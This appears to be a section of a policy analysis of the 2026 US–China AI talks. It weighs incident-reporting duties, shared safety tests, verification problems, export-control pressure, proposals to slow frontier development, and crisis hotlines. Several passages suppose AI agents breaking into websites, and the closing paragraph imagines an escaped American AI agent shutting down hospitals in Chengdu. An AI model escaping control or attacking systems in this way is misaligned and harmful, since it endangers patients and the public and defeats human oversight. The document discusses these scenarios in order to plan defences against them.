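A duty to give notice is easiest to check when the harm is obvious. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent breaking into websites in either country would be one likely trigger for a warning. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would cover fewer incidents but would be easier to enforce, because a country may never detect a website break-in. Triolo added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

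Agreement on common tests is less certain. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposed in May that the two countries discuss baseline tests for extreme risks, comparable to crash tests for cars. It noted that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests, and that an Anthropic co-founder said the results were similar to his company's. American officials can download a Chinese open model and repeat the tests, but Chinese officials can't do the same with a model like Mythos, which its maker withholds. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that neither country has put one institution clearly in charge of evaluating models.

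Sharing test methods could also help a rival improve its models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in July that a technique is probably worth giving even to an adversary if it makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. That rule is sensible, but the two effects will seldom be so easy to measure.

A ban on attacking hospitals or banks has the weaknesses of the 2015 norm. The victim can see the damage but may not be able to show who caused it. Verifying that a human had approved an attack would be even harder, since the victim sees only the result.

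Sharing flaws would help most directly in the scenario, because both countries would get the patch. A government can quickly confirm that a flaw it receives is real, but it cannot tell how many others the sender has kept. Sharing the tools that find flaws would be even harder. By July, Anthropic's programme for defenders had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Its chief executive had also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Either government can still report a flaw to the software's maker, which protects both countries without a treaty.

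Limits on computing power would at least apply to physical objects, though Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspections and ceilings cannot work for computing time, model files or skilled people. American chip controls show that buyers can easily get around even limits on hardware. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents, which found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. A limit on capability would be the hardest to verify, because a company could release a model that meets it and secretly use a stronger one.

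Rivals are therefore most likely to agree to a binding duty to report serious incidents, and an accident is the event most likely to persuade them. Limits on what AI systems can do would need much more inspection, and no version of the scenario makes that inspection easier to accept.

### Confidence-building or negotiation

Most analysts who wrote about the US–China talks in 2026 wanted some form of dialogue, but they disagreed about its purpose. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judges the steps announced in September by the standard of confidence-building measures, which the September channel could meet. She writes that the steps are not arms control because they would not restrain AI development or change the balance of power, and nobody would verify or enforce them.

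R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* also favours crisis channels but warns that talks can lead to binding agreements, as they did with the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. It argues that the United States should refuse any enforceable limit on its AI companies. Talks don't always lead to such limits, however. The 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea never became a limit on ships.

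MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep negotiation out of the dialogue for now. Technical experts would exchange information on risks and remedies, and each government would adopt whatever it found useful, regardless of what the other did. This removes the need for verification, but it also means the dialogue can't achieve the main purpose of arms control, which is to produce restraint that is worthwhile only if the rival accepts it too. Triolo had suggested, among other things, a crisis mechanism with red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations. MacCarthy and Schonander thought this too ambitious for the next phase. The September texts contained no red lines for cyber operations.

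MacCarthy and Schonander present Chris McGuire as wanting the dialogue to aim for constraints on both countries. McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, is more pessimistic in his own article, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He wrote before the May summit that Trump should not seek an agreement yet. He argued that China was only about eight months behind the United States and believed it could catch up, so it would refuse meaningful constraints, and that nobody could verify them anyway. VOA reports that after the September summit he said its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

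### Pressure, or waiting for a crisis

McGuire sees three ways to change China's position. The United States could loosen its chip controls, tighten them, or wait for an AI version of the Cuban missile crisis. He rejects waiting because it would make American security depend on a disaster bad enough to change Beijing's mind. But he accepts that such a crisis might work. He writes that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing substantial before October 1962, and that China has never had a comparable experience.

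McGuire's two historical claims are too strong. They overlook the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 and China's nuclear scare in 1969, after which Chinese leaders turned to the United States rather than seeking arms control. A frightening AI incident might likewise lead China to seek protection rather than limits on AI.

McGuire's plan is "maximum pressure". He estimates that tighter controls could extend the American lead to between 18 and 24 months. Under this plan, China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on both sides, and fear being caught if it cheated. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking is some evidence that pressure can work. But in 2015 China gave up much less than it would by accepting limits on AI, and it could avoid the threatened sanctions by making a promise. McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the talks, so it is unclear what China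 would gain by agreeing. A longer lead might also make Washington less willing to accept limits on itself.

Other American analysts also oppose trading chips for safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) urged Washington in May to reject any deal that eased chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the two subjects separate. They have good reasons, since China could use the chips and then break its promise. But refusing the trade rules out the concession China has asked for most often, leaving mainly threats and shared fear to persuade it.

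In a paper published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg oppose arms control even after a shock. They expect American courts to enforce a treaty on American companies while the Communist Party lets Chinese ones ignore it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance, but leave out the INF Treaty, which inspectors verified. Their objection is serious for limits that nobody can verify, but much weaker for a duty to report incidents, because a state gains little by hiding an accident that its rival can already see.

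They would instead deny China chips, manufacturing tools and expertise. That policy doesn't require Chinese promises, but it relies on controls they describe as leaky. It also would not protect American hospitals from a gang using an already public model.

### Slowing development

The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to go further and discuss "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Its authors argue that the two governments do not need to trust each other if both understand what losing control of AI could cost them. They proposed five results:

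1. an emergency line for urgent safety concerns;
2. a shared definition of a "genuine security threat";
3. a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
4. a declaration that both countries should publish research on controlling AI;
5. a joint statement by the two presidents.

The September texts announced the line and a further exchange of views but did not mention pacing. On 8 September, Bessent had already rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The historian Niall Ferguson had gone further than the Center in June, calling in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) for a rapid move to détente based on AI arms control, though he admitted there was little sign of an agreement.

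Bessent's objection is hard to answer without verification, because a country that slows down alone may fall behind. Publishing safety research avoids this problem, though it would not slow either country down. The Center argues that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not, because Chinese companies could use the work to make their own models safer.

### Talking before the first crisis

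Just after the September summit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued in *Before the first AI crisis*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. These talks can be slow. Jake Sullivan writes in Mint (*China and America must get serious about AI risk*) that the Lima statement's one sentence on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, though hardly any reasonable person would argue against it.

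In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren set out a detailed plan for creating this habit. They would model a standing dialogue on the U.S. and Chinese militaries' existing talks about safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set procedures for warnings and review each incident. They find that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful.

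Calls on a new line could still go unanswered. The two countries have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a military one since 2008, according to Lawfare. In AsiaOne's report, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days.

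Regular meetings could settle some responses in advance, though they would not change how Chinese leaders make decisions. If an American AI agent were shutting down hospitals in Chengdu, technical staff in Washington could confirm that it had escaped and say which company ran it. Their Chinese counterparts could acknowledge the message and report what they were seeing, provided their leaders had authorised this before the crisis.
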